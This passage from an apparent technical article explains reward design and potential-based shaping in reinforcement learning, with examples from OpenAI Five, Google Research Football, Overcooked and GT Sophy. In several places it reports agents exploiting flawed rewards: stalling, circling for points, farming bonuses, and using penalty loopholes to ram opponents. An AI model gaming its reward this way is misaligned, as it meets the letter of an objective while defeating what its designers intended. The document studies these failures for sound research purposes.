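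Critics can also object that much of the credit belongs to aids other than the reward. AlphaZero's search needs perfect knowledge of the rules, and self-play needs a game with at least two sides. DeepNash used extra code to filter out clear mistakes after training, and the former world champion Vincent de Boer helped find weaknesses in successive versions.

Defenders of result-only rewards usually answer that such aids help the agent to win without rewarding it for anything else. Perolat and colleagues argue that the other ways of stabilising self-play, including reward shaping and expert data, are hard to tune and don't easily carry over to new games. This is a good answer for two-player games with fast simulators, but it is much less useful for long single-player games, where the agent has no equal opponent and may have no easy place to start.

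### What a result leaves out

Rewarding only the result also leaves out everything the designers want apart from winning. AlphaZero's training gives every win the same value, so the program has little reason to win quickly or by a wide margin. Players noticed that when Ataraxos is behind, it stalls and pesters its opponent, which the researchers call "tactics some humans consider rude". It is also more willing than people to accept an early draw if playing on would lower its expected result. Both habits are consistent with successful training, because they help to maximise the reward.

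Even when they reward only the result, designers must decide how much a draw is worth. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and an agent can take a guaranteed draw or launch an attack that wins 45 per cent of the time and loses 55 per cent. If a draw is worth 0, the agent takes it, because the attack is worth 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1. If the designers value a draw at −1, the same as a loss, the agent attacks.

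Sutton and Barto argue against rewarding the means of winning, not against rewarding other things designers want for their own sake, such as short games. Designers can also change the rules of the game. Competitive Stratego limits how long a player may chase an opponent's piece, and Ataraxos's simulator enforced that limit, so the reward didn't need a penalty for endless chasing.

Both remedies depend on the designers noticing what the result leaves out, including unintended ways to meet the win condition. The designers also have to separate ends from means, which can be difficult. A penalty for stalling is consistent with Sutton and Barto's argument if the designers object to stalling in itself, but if they add it because they believe active players win more often, they are telling the agent how to play.

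## The case for hand-designed dense rewards

Long games give an agent few results to learn from, and in a single-player game such as Pokémon Red, an untrained agent may never reach one. Designers usually know what progress looks like in such games, so supporters of hand-designed dense rewards want to reward progress as it happens. Designers can also use the reward to encourage other behaviour they want, such as fair play.

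Supporters accept that an agent may chase a bonus at the expense of the game, but they argue that designers can limit the damage by choosing the form of the bonuses carefully and changing them when the agent misbehaves.

### OpenAI Five's reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing enemy heroes and weak computer-controlled units called creeps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned by self-play to control all five heroes on a team. It acts 7.5 times a second, so it makes about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game.

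Over so many steps, discounting can almost erase the result. In several of the experiments, a reward's weight fell to 37 per cent after three minutes of game time. A win 45 minutes away has a weight of about three ten-millionths, so it adds less to the return than a single unit of gold gained immediately. A skilled agent improved when the researchers resumed its training with a horizon longer than these three minutes, up to the 6 to 12 minutes they tried. But even with a 12-minute horizon, a win at the end of a 45-minute game has a weight of about 2 per cent at the beginning. For most of the game, the agent therefore learns mainly from the events its designers chose to reward as progress.

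The team wrote the reward once, at the start of the project, from its members' knowledge of Dota 2, and later made only minor changes. Some of the weights were:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero involved |
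| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | the hero involved |
| Dying | −1 | the hero involved |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero involved |
| Landing the final blow on a creep | −0.16 | the hero involved |

The last two weights are negative even though both events help a team win. Each event also brings gold and experience, which the reward already counts, and the designers thought the total was too high. For example, the deduction for landing the final blow on a creep lowers the total reward for that event to about 0.4.

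Other details of the reward reflect the researchers' opinions about the game. Two-thirds of the reward for a building comes gradually as it loses health, so an attack that fails to destroy it still earns something. Losing the first half of a hero's health reduces the reward by about 0.56 and losing the second half reduces it by about 1.44, because damage matters more to a hero who is close to death. The researchers never tuned this health formula.

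Three further rules change the rewards before the agent learns from them.

The first subtracts the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so equal gains cancel out. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could both earn a high return by leaving each other alone and collecting gold.

The second scales down rewards as the game goes on. Heroes grow much stronger over time and would otherwise earn most of their rewards late in the game, so training would neglect the early stages. Every reward except the one for winning or losing is multiplied by

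0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the start. This also makes winning more important relative to everything else. At the start, about 830 units of gold are worth as much as a win, but after 40 minutes it takes about 6,400.

The third rule, "team spirit", controls how far heroes share their rewards. If hero i earns ρ_i and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

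With τ at 0, all heroes keep their own rewards. With τ at 1, everyone on the team receives the average.

### One kill, worked through

Suppose a hero kills an enemy hero ten minutes into the game and gains 300 gold and 400 experience (these amounts are invented, and the example ignores changes in health). The hero receives a reward of 1.8 for the gold, 0.8 for the experience and −0.6 for the kill itself, a total of 2.0. Scaling for game time reduces this total to 1.2 and the victim's penalty for dying from −1 to −0.6.

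The killer's team now has an average of 0.24 and the enemy team an average of −0.12. Subtracting the enemy average adds 0.12 to the reward of every hero on the killer's team, while the enemy heroes each lose 0.24. The final rewards depend on team spirit:

| Team spirit τ | Killer | Each teammate | Victim | Each other enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 | 0.12 | −0.84 | −0.24 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.19 | −0.70 | −0.28 |
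| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

The ten rewards add up to zero in every row, apart from rounding. At τ = 0, it is easy to learn from the killer's reward that the attack worked. At τ = 1, a teammate on the far side of the map receives the same reward as the killer, which suits a team game but makes it harder to learn whose actions led to it.

Berner and colleagues wanted the agent to end up with full team spirit (τ = 1), but lower values worked better early in training. The run with τ = 0 learned fastest at the beginning, and τ = 0.5 did best at the later stages they tested. They expected τ = 1 to be best later still, but did not test this in the comparison.

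### What OpenAI Five's success shows

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil in April 2019. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 public games, although many opponents gave up early. It played with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI Five therefore reached the highest level of play with a hand-written reward full of rough guesses. But the researchers also used enormous computing power, and a small run that rewarded only wins and losses also learned to play reasonably well, though more slowly.

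The bonuses seemed to affect how the agent played. At one stage, all five heroes staytogether in one of the three lanes between the bases, which earned more in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. In response, the designers assigned heroes to lanes at random and subtracted 0.15 from the reward for every second a hero spent in the wrong one. Before any scaling, the penalty for a minute in the wrong lane was 9, almost twice the reward for winning. The team later tested training without the lane assignments and found that they had made little difference.

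This example can support either side. The designers noticed a bad habit and acted on it, as supporters of hand-designed rewards say they will. But they added a large penalty that the agent probably didn't need, and only a separate experiment revealed this.

Bonuses can outweigh the result in other games too. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes a similar reward for a simplified real-time strategy game. A win is worth 10, a loss −10 and each new combat unit 4, so five extra units make up the difference between winning and losing. The researchers picked these weights by hand with very little tuning. They acknowledged that an agent could earn more from other rewarded behaviour than from winning, and they reported wins and losses separately.

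### Paying each bonus only once

One way to limit distortion is to cap the amount an agent can earn from bonuses. *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) offers two rewards for its simulated football matches. The first is 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. The second adds 0.1 the first time the agent's team has the ball in each of ten "checkpoint" regions, which divide the opponent's half by distance from the goal.

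The agent can collect each checkpoint's reward only once per match. Otherwise, it could carry the ball back and forth across a boundary and earn the equivalent of a goal with every ten crossings. When the agent scores, it also receives the rewards for any checkpoints it has missed. A long-range goal therefore earns the same total as a run through all ten regions followed by a goal, so the agent has no reason to delay a good shot to visit more regions.

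The cap doesn't remove every distortion. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses checkpoints in a short scenario that ends when the agent scores or loses the ball. Suppose that, under the original rules, an agent in this scenario has collected five checkpoints and has a 30 per cent chance of scoring if it shoots. A goal would earn 1 plus the remaining 0.5 in checkpoint rewards, so the expected reward for shooting is 0.45. If the agent runs through the other five regions and then loses the ball, it earns 0.5 for certain. Without discounting, the agent should choose the run, even though it never leads to a goal. The problem is smaller in a full match, because once the agent has collected all the checkpoints, only goals earn it more reward.

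Kurach and colleagues found that checkpoints often helped a great deal. They trained each agent five times per setting and tuned the hyperparameters separately for each reward. After 500 million steps against the hardest opponent, the IMPALA algorithm lost by an average of 0.47 goals a match with the goal-only reward and won by 3.15 with checkpoints. After 50 million steps against the medium opponent, PPO lost by 0.84 goals with the goal-only reward and won by 1.11 with checkpoints.

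The benefit depended on the algorithm, so designers can't assume that a sensible bonus will help every learner equally. Adding checkpoints to the goal-only reward lowered the average winning margin of a version of DQN from 8.16 goals to 7.06 against the easy opponent, but raised it from 0.27 to 1.20 against the hardest.

### Fading the bonuses out

Designers can also use bonuses to get the agent started and then withdraw them. The learner receives

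r = r_task + c · r_bonus

where the coefficient c falls from 1 to 0 during training. By the end, only the original task earns anything, and a habit that existed only to collect bonuses no longer pays.

The cooperative cooking game Overcooked suits this method. Two players have to collect ingredients, cook soup and deliver it before time runs out. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), each delivery earns the team a reward of 20, and sub-tasks such as placing an onion in a pot earn 3. If a soup needs three onions, filling the pot earns 9, almost half the reward for a delivery, even if nobody serves the soup. With c at 0.5, filling the pot would earn 4.5, and with c at 0 it would earn nothing.

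Bonuses of this kind can change how agents play even when the kitchen stays the same. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) lists several possible weights for each event in Overcooked, such as −5, 0 or 5 for picking up an onion. In *CooT* (2026), Wang, Chuang and colleagues trained agents on different combinations of event rewards to give them different habits, then taught another agent to cooperate with them. Designers who only want as many soups as possible have good reason to remove such rewards before training ends.

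When designers withdraw a dense reward affects whether the agent can keep learning without it. In the corridor with 20 junctions, suppose they withdraw the reward for correct turns once the agent has learned the first 15. It still has to guess the last five, but it will reach the exit about once in 32 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If they withdraw the reward when it has learned only the first two, it will reach the exit about once in 262,144 attempts.

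If designers fade the dense reward too late, the agent may rarely try anything except the habit it has practised for most of its training, and so may not discover that another approach now earns more. Its value estimates will also be out of date. Designers who use fading have to choose a schedule instead of weights, although the final reward is at least the one they wanted.

### Letting results choose the weights

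If designers know which events matter but not how much, they can let competition set the weights. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) used this approach in a capture-the-flag game based on the shooter Quake III Arena. Each agent in a population had its own internal reward in addition to the sparse reward for winning.

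Each agent learns to maximise its own internal reward. Agents that win more often pass their settings on to others in the population, with small random changes that provide new reward weights to try. Suppose one agent gives itself 0.5 for tagging an opponent and another gives itself 0.1. If the second wins more matches, the first may copy its weight and then try 0.12. An agent that earns plenty of internal reward but keeps losing has little influence on later agents.

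The trained agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. This is a good answer to the complaint that designers are guessing, because their guesses are kept only if they do well on the real objective. But the designers need enough computing power to train a whole population, and selection only corrects flaws in the rewards that affect match results.

### Rewarding sportsmanship

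The strongest case for a hand-designed reward comes from motor racing, where finishing first is only part of what people expect. Drivers who ram their opponents may gain places, but human judges, or stewards, can penalise them. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent, GT Sophy, to race against some of the world's best Gran Turismo Sport players.

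The game ran only on PlayStation consoles and in real time, so the researchers couldn't simulate billions of races. They usually trained GT Sophy on 10 to 20 consoles, each running up to 20 cars. They rewarded the agent for every metre it advanced along the track and penalised it for leaving the track, hitting walls and, on two of the three tracks, letting its tyres slip. It learned to get round the track within a few hours and was faster than 95 per cent of the human players in the reference data within a day or two. It then needed at least nine more days of training to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap time.

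These rewards needed safeguards because an agent can advance quickly by cutting corners. The designers gave no reward for progress made off the track and added a penalty for driving there, which rose with speed. When they removed that penalty, average lap times on one track rose from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps that stayed within bounds fell from 98 to 90 per cent. The penalty apparently helped the agent learn to drive faster as well as stay within bounds.

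Rewarding progress alone also failed to make GT Sophy race, because it could follow a fast opponent at a safe distance and collect its reward without risking a crash. The designers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. If the agent gains 10 metres on an opponent and then loses them, the two amounts cancel. With a reward for gains alone, it could have earned more by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same car.

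Sutton and Barto's objection applies to the rewards for progress and passing, but not to a penalty for collisions if the designers want clean driving for its own sake.

### Balancing speed against fouls

Getting that penalty right took several attempts. GT Sophy could detect contact with another car, but the game provided no information about who was to blame. The designers first penalised every collision equally, according to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022). The agent became timid, sometimes braking near other cars or giving way to them. When the designers made the penalty very large as a demonstration, the agent pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove round alone.

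The designers then tried to penalise only the collisions that GT Sophy caused. They considered training a program to assign blame but had too few labelled examples, so they wrote rules based on their data and conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit opponents without a penalty. Just over a week before its first public races, in July 2021, GT Sophy was pushing cars out of the way and blocking aggressively, and expert players warned that stewards would disqualify it.

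The solution combined both ideas. The designers gave GT Sophy a small penalty for any collision, whoever was at fault, which closed the loopholes. They added a further penalty for hitting a car from behind, proportional to the square of the difference in speed. On the fast Sarthe circuit, they added a third penalty for collisions that the agent had probably caused, because raising the general penalty had made it too timid there.

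When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of these penalties, GT Sophy became much more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged the resulting agents far too unsporting.

The agent's behaviour around other cars depended on its training opponents as well as the penalties. Sony AI reported an experiment that varied only the opponents, with five agents trained against each group. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Those that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents gave the best results for both collisions and competitiveness. Better driving skills and better opponents also help explain why the general collision penalty no longer made GT Sophy timid.

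In July 2021, a team of four human drivers beat four copies of GT Sophy by 86 points to 70. The agents committed two collision offences and received one warning, while the humans committed one offence. GT Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. By then the designers had changed the training scenarios, network size and opponents as well as the rewards, so the improvement can't be credited to the rewards alone. In the October race at Sarthe, GT Sophy's conduct was acceptable but no better than the humans'. It received two penalties for excessive contact, and they received one penalty and two warnings.

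The designers also relied on people to judge what the reward couldn't capture. They saved thousands of policies during training, filtered them by lap times and collisions, and had a committee review the best using rankings, plots and videos. Test drivers then raced against the finalists. At Sarthe, where eight cars rush into a tight series of bends soon after the start, no single policy was ideal, so the designers used a polite policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver in those bends and fell to last place, but recovered to win.

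## The case for shaping that cannot change the best policy

With a bonus of 0.2 for each captured chess piece, a loss after 13 captures can be worth more than a win after two. The problem disappears if the designers subtract 0.2 for every capture when the game ends. The agent still gets immediate feedback from captures, but a win is again worth 1 in total and a loss −1.

Potential-based shaping turns this idea into a general method. Its supporters accept that agents in long games need guidance before the result, and they share Sutton and Barto's worry that agents may pursue the guidance instead of the goal. They argue that designers can avoid this risk by giving the added rewards one particular mathematical form.

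### The theorem and a small example

The designers choose a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. States that look closer to success usually get higher numbers. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the game's own:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the learner's discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever numbers the designers choose for Φ.

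Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* use an example with four states in a row and a goal at the end. Each move between neighbouring states gives a reward of −1, the final move to the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To draw the agent towards the goal, the designers add 3 for each step forward between the four states. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. A simulated bicycle rode in circles for much the same reason.

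Suppose the designers instead give the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A step forward still gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2, but a step back gives −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back therefore gives a total of −2, the same as without shaping. The direct run to the goal returns 106 instead of 97, and every other route from the start to the goal also gains 9.

### Why the added rewards cancel

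Take an episode that passes through the states s_0, s_1 and so on up to s_T. The shaping rewards, with their discounts, add up to

Σ γ^t · [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

where the sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1. Every state in between contributes twice. On arriving at s_1, for example, the agent gains γΦ(s_1). On leaving, it loses Φ(s_1), which the discount for one step of delay reduces to γΦ(s_1). The two amounts cancel, and only the two ends of the path remain.

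The agent cannot influence Φ(s_0), because the episode always starts there. The other term vanishes if the game goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a game that ends, the designers can make it vanish by setting the potential of the final state to 0. Either way, shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s_0). The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal in the original game.

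The theorem can also be derived from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions that follow. If Q*(s, a) is the value of action a in state s when the agent plays perfectly afterwards, then

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)]

where R is the game's reward, E is the average over the states s′ that the action may lead to, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Klassen subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

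Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaped reward, so the equation is the Bellman equation of the shaped game, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. When γ is below 1, a Bellman equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ must be the action values of the shaped game. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change.

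### In what sense no other form will do

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As Parr (2024) explains in *Shaping*, any added reward that does not have the potential-based form changes the best policy in at least one game, though not necessarily in the one the designers are working on.

In the corridor with 20 junctions, a reward of 0.05 for each correct turn is not potential-based, because the agent keeps what it has earned when an attempt ends. Yet the best policy is still to make 20 correct turns. In a game where the player could walk back to an earlier junction, the same reward could give the agent an incentive to keep repeating one turn.

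*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which other changes to the reward are harmless when the environment is known and fixed. One is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose each coin is worth 1, and a chest contains 2 coins half the time and is otherwise empty. Giving the agent 1 for every chest it opens, instead of rewarding it for the coins, doesn't affect the best policy. But if the environment changes so that only one chest in ten contains coins, a chest is worth 0.2 on average and the agent still gets 1, which can change the best policy.

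Designers can use such changes safely only if they know how likely each outcome is, and reinforcement learning is most useful when they don't. Partial knowledge doesn't help much. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that the potential-based form remains the only safe kind of added reward even if the guarantee has to hold for a far smaller range of possible game dynamics. This generality has made the form attractive for other purposes too. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes, Gupta and colleagues rewrote exploration bonuses as potentials.

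### Choosing a potential

The guarantee covers every potential, including useless ones, so designers still have to find one that helps. The ideal choice for Φ is the value of each state under perfect play. Every state in the shaped game then has a value of 0, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward.

In the corridor, this ideal potential is γ^(20−k) at junction k. A correct turn then gives a reward of exactly 0. A wrong turn ends the attempt, where the potential is 0, so it gives a reward of −γ^(20−k). With γ = 0.99, that is about −0.83 at the first junction and −1 at the last. An agent that remembers every outcome makes at most one mistake at each junction, so it again needs at most 21 attempts. The designers need to know the order of the junctions to write this potential, but not which turns are correct.

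Designers of larger games don't know the true values and have to estimate them. Ng and colleagues first did this in a square grid, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1. An attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so the agent could expect to advance about 0.8 squares per step towards the goal. The researchers therefore estimated a state's value as

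Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

where the distance is the number of horizontal and vertical moves. On a 10 by 10 grid, the start is 18 moves from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. A move one square closer earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and a move one square away costs 2.25. The researchers also tried half this potential, under which a step closer still costs 0.375 but a step away costs 1.625.

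In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance alone is a bad guide here, because the next flag may lie in the opposite direction. The researchers estimated the number of steps t for the direct trip to the goal and used

Φ₀(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of sub-goals completed so far. If t is 20, the potential rises from −18 to −14 when the agent picks up the first flag, so the flag earns 4. The estimate treats the five stages as equally long and assumes the agent is halfway through its current one. The researchers also tried a more finely tuned estimate.

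The researchers compared these potentials with learning from the original reward. Klassen concludes from the experiments that thinking in potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards. But both grids were small, and the researchers could write a good estimate in one line. In a maze, straight-line distance may draw the agent into a dead end. The best policy would still lead out, but the agent would first have to learn to accept a run of negative rewards.

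### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explained how potentials influence an agent without changing its goal. It compared two learners that each keep a table of action values. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives only the game's own rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to the value of every action in state s.

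Both use Q-learning, which changes the value of an action after each move by

α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

where r is the reward received and α is the learning rate. In Klassen's example, suppose both agents step from the second state, with a potential of 3, to the third, with a potential of 6. Let α be 0.1. The shaped learner starts with values of 0 and receives −1 + 3 = 2, so its value for the step rises by 0.2. The other learner starts with values of 3 and 6 and receives −1. Its error is −1 + 6 − 3 = 2, so its value also rises by 0.2, from 3 to 3.2.

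Wiewiora proved by induction that the two tables change by the same amount after every move, provided the learners have the same experiences. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between those actions' values. These rules include always picking the highest value, doing so with occasional random moves, and the usual method of giving better actions higher probabilities. Under any of them, the two learners choose each action with the same probability throughout training.

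A potential therefore works like a set of first guesses about which states are promising. An algorithm that reaches the best policy from any starting values will also reach it with shaping, but poor guesses can cause long delays. Wiewiora noted that if an agent's values start too low, the time it needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the game. If they start too high, each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it tries others. In games without chance, the time to find the goal then grows only polynomially.

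For small games, Wiewiora recommended setting the starting values directly instead of changing the rewards. This is much harder with a neural network, whose weights each affect the values of many states, so designers of larger agents still have a reason to use shaping rewards.

### Building the wrapper correctly

In code, a potential-based reward needs a wrapper that remembers the potential of the previous state:

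```python
class PotentialShaping(gym.Wrapper):
    def __init__(self, env, phi, gamma):
        super().__init__(env)
        self.phi, self.gamma = phi, gamma

    def reset(self, **kwargs):
        obs, info = self.env.reset(**kwargs)
        self.last = self.phi(obs)
        return obs, info

    def step(self, action):
        obs, r, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        new = 0.0 if terminated else self.phi(obs)
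        r += self.gamma * new - self.last
        self.last = new
        return obs, r, terminated, truncated, info
```

In this short program, a wrong potential at the end of an episode or a wrong value of γ can void the guarantee.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the first problem with an example in which the agent can move from one state to either of two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the wrapper adds these potentials to the reward, discounted by γ, the worse ending is worth 1,000γ and the better one 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the worse ending whenever γ is above about 0.1, as it almost always is in practice. With both final potentials set to 0, the endings are worth 0 and 100 again. In Klassen's example, a potential of 9 at the goal does no harm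 because the game has only one ending and no discounting.

Time limits need the same care, because they can end an episode in any state. Grześ requires a potential of 0 wherever an episode stops, although the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue. This is right for a learner that treats the time limit as the end of the game. Some learners treat it as an interruption and add the estimated value of the state where play stopped. That estimate already includes −Φ for the state, so the wrapper must keep the state's usual potential to cancel it. The code above is written for these learners.

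The wrapper's γ must also match the learner's. Parr notes that programmers sometimes leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 is in a state with a potential of 10, next to an exit that gives a reward of 1. With the correct formula, leaving yields 1 − 10 = −9. Waiting yields −0.5 per step, a discounted total of −10 if the agent waits forever, so it leaves. Without the discount in the wrapper, leaving still yields −9 but waiting yields 0, so the best policy is never to leave.

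Grześ showed that designers who leave γ out can preserve the best policy only by tailoring the added rewards to the game's transition probabilities. But the mistake isn't always serious. *SAT-MARL* (2020) used a γ of 1 for shaping and mostly 0.95 for learning, and the researchers judged the practical effect negligible in their task.

### When the best policy is unchanged but hard to learn

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding a constant to every potential can determine whether an agent learns at all, even though it leaves the differences in potential between states unchanged.

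Adding a constant c to Φ changes the reward for every step except the last by (γ − 1)c. At γ = 0.95, setting c to −20 adds 1 to each of these steps. When all the action values start at the same number Q₀, the learner raises the value of an action it has just tried only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. If the reward is below that threshold, the learner lowers the action's value, even if the step was in the right direction. Müller and Kudenko therefore chose c so that, at the start of training, steps to a higher potential raise an action's value and steps to a lower potential reduce it.

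They tested this in a grid where the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, with starting values of −1, 0 and 1. Although the potential was a perfect guide to the shortest route, the agent learned that route within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting values.

When the researchers changed the reward to −1 per step, the matching constant was about −20. Because the potential had to return to 0 at the end of an episode, the constant alone added about 20 to the final step, wherever the episode ended and even if the agent had run out of time. Some of the five runs for each setting learned very quickly, but others kept returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode, and never learned the route within the training budget. Ending the episode brought no real gain, because the agent also gave up the extra 1 that the constant added to every later step, which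 adds up to 20 at γ = 0.95, but the agent had not yet learned how much continuing was worth.

With DQN, the constant again made a large difference. In CartPole, the agent could barely balance the pole when the constant raised the reward per step. This may be the same side effect, since at γ = 0.99 a constant that adds 1 per step also adds 100 for dropping the pole. When the constant lowered the reward per step or left it unchanged, the agent learned faster than it did without shaping. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill and the agent loses 1 per step, the best constant added 1 per step, offsetting the loss. Müller and Kudenko ran each setting ten times in both games.

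Large potentials cause a related problem. At γ = 0.99, a move from a potential of 100 to one of 101 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01, so the agent receives a small penalty for making progress. Müller and Kudenko used potentials that grow exponentially, so small improvements raise the potential enough to outweigh the discount.

Neural networks weaken the guarantee further, because nobody has proved that they will find the best policy even under the original reward. *SAT-MARL* makes this point about DQN. Preserving the best policy is little help if the agent learns a worse one. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested this in their game with an invisible path by subtracting 1/128 from the reward for each step off the path. The best policy stayed the same, but all six networks they tried ended with a success rate of zero unless they also received an exploration bonus. The penalty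 was not potential-based, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that training can fail badly even when the best policy is unchanged.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines the other conditions the guarantee depends on in modern systems, especially when the shaping changes during training. DQN, for example, stores past moves and learns from them repeatedly. If designers revise Φ halfway through, the stored rewards are based on the old version and the new ones on the revised version, so they no longer cancel.

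*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping rewards on a running humanoid robot. The robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards. Their main advantage was that the results depended much less on how the researchers weighted them. Designers who would otherwise spend weeks adjusting weights may value that more than speed.

### Several players

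In a game with several learning agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so there may be no single best policy for shaping to preserve. The natural alternative is to preserve the set of Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. DeepNash was trained to approach such an equilibrium in Stratego.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. If all the other players' strategies are fixed, shaping changes the remaining player's return by −Φ(s_0), whichever strategy it chooses, so a switch that didn't raise its return before shaping doesn't raise it afterwards. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the result to players with different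 potentials and proves that other forms of shaping can change the equilibria in some games.

The potential must depend only on the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts such a potential with a reward for another player's success. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting is always better for the individual, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, each gets 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one defects and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, but only because the new rewards have changed the game. OpenAI Five's designers deliberately changed the players' incentives in this way with the team spirit rule.

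Preserving the equilibria doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which earns 9, and a risky one, where the agents earn 10 if they then choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe route and coordinating on the risky one are both equilibria. Failing to coordinate on the risky route isn't an equilibrium, because the first agent could do better by taking the safe route.

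The researchers trained the agents 100 times with each of several rewards. The agents learned to coordinate in 72 per cent of runs without shaping, and in every run with potentials that rose towards the reward of 10. When the potentials rose towards the loss of 10 instead, the agents never learned to coordinate and settled on the safe route, which is a worse equilibrium. Fast learning did not indicate a good potential, since these agents settled after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000.

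Even the bad potentials could not make the agents settle for the loss of 10. The agents learned to take that loss when the researchers instead gave them ordinary bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the states leading to it, and didn't subtract the bonuses afterwards. Grześ showed that potentials can also teach agents to lose if the game ends at the losing state and the wrapper doesn't set that state's potential to 0.

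A bad potential only slows learning for a single agent with a reliable algorithm, but it can permanently keep several agents from reaching the better outcome, even though every condition of the theorem holds.

### Faults in the original reward

The theorem guarantees that adding a potential preserves the best policy under the original reward, but that reward may be wrong. In the boat-racing game, the agent earned more points by circling than by finishing. A potential that rises along the course might bring the boat to the finish line more often early in training, but circling would still have the higher return. If a wrapper has already clipped a 100-point reward to 1, an agent trained with an added potential will still prefer a route with three 1-point rewards to the route with the clipped reward.

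For the same reason, designers can't use potentials to add a goal that the original reward lacks. Suppose the designers of GT Sophy had written their collision penalty as a potential that fell by 1 with each crash. The agent would have lost 1 on impact and, without discounting, regained it at the end of the race. The penalty would not have changed how reckless and careful driving ranked. To make the agent drive cleanly permanently, the designers had to change which policy was best.

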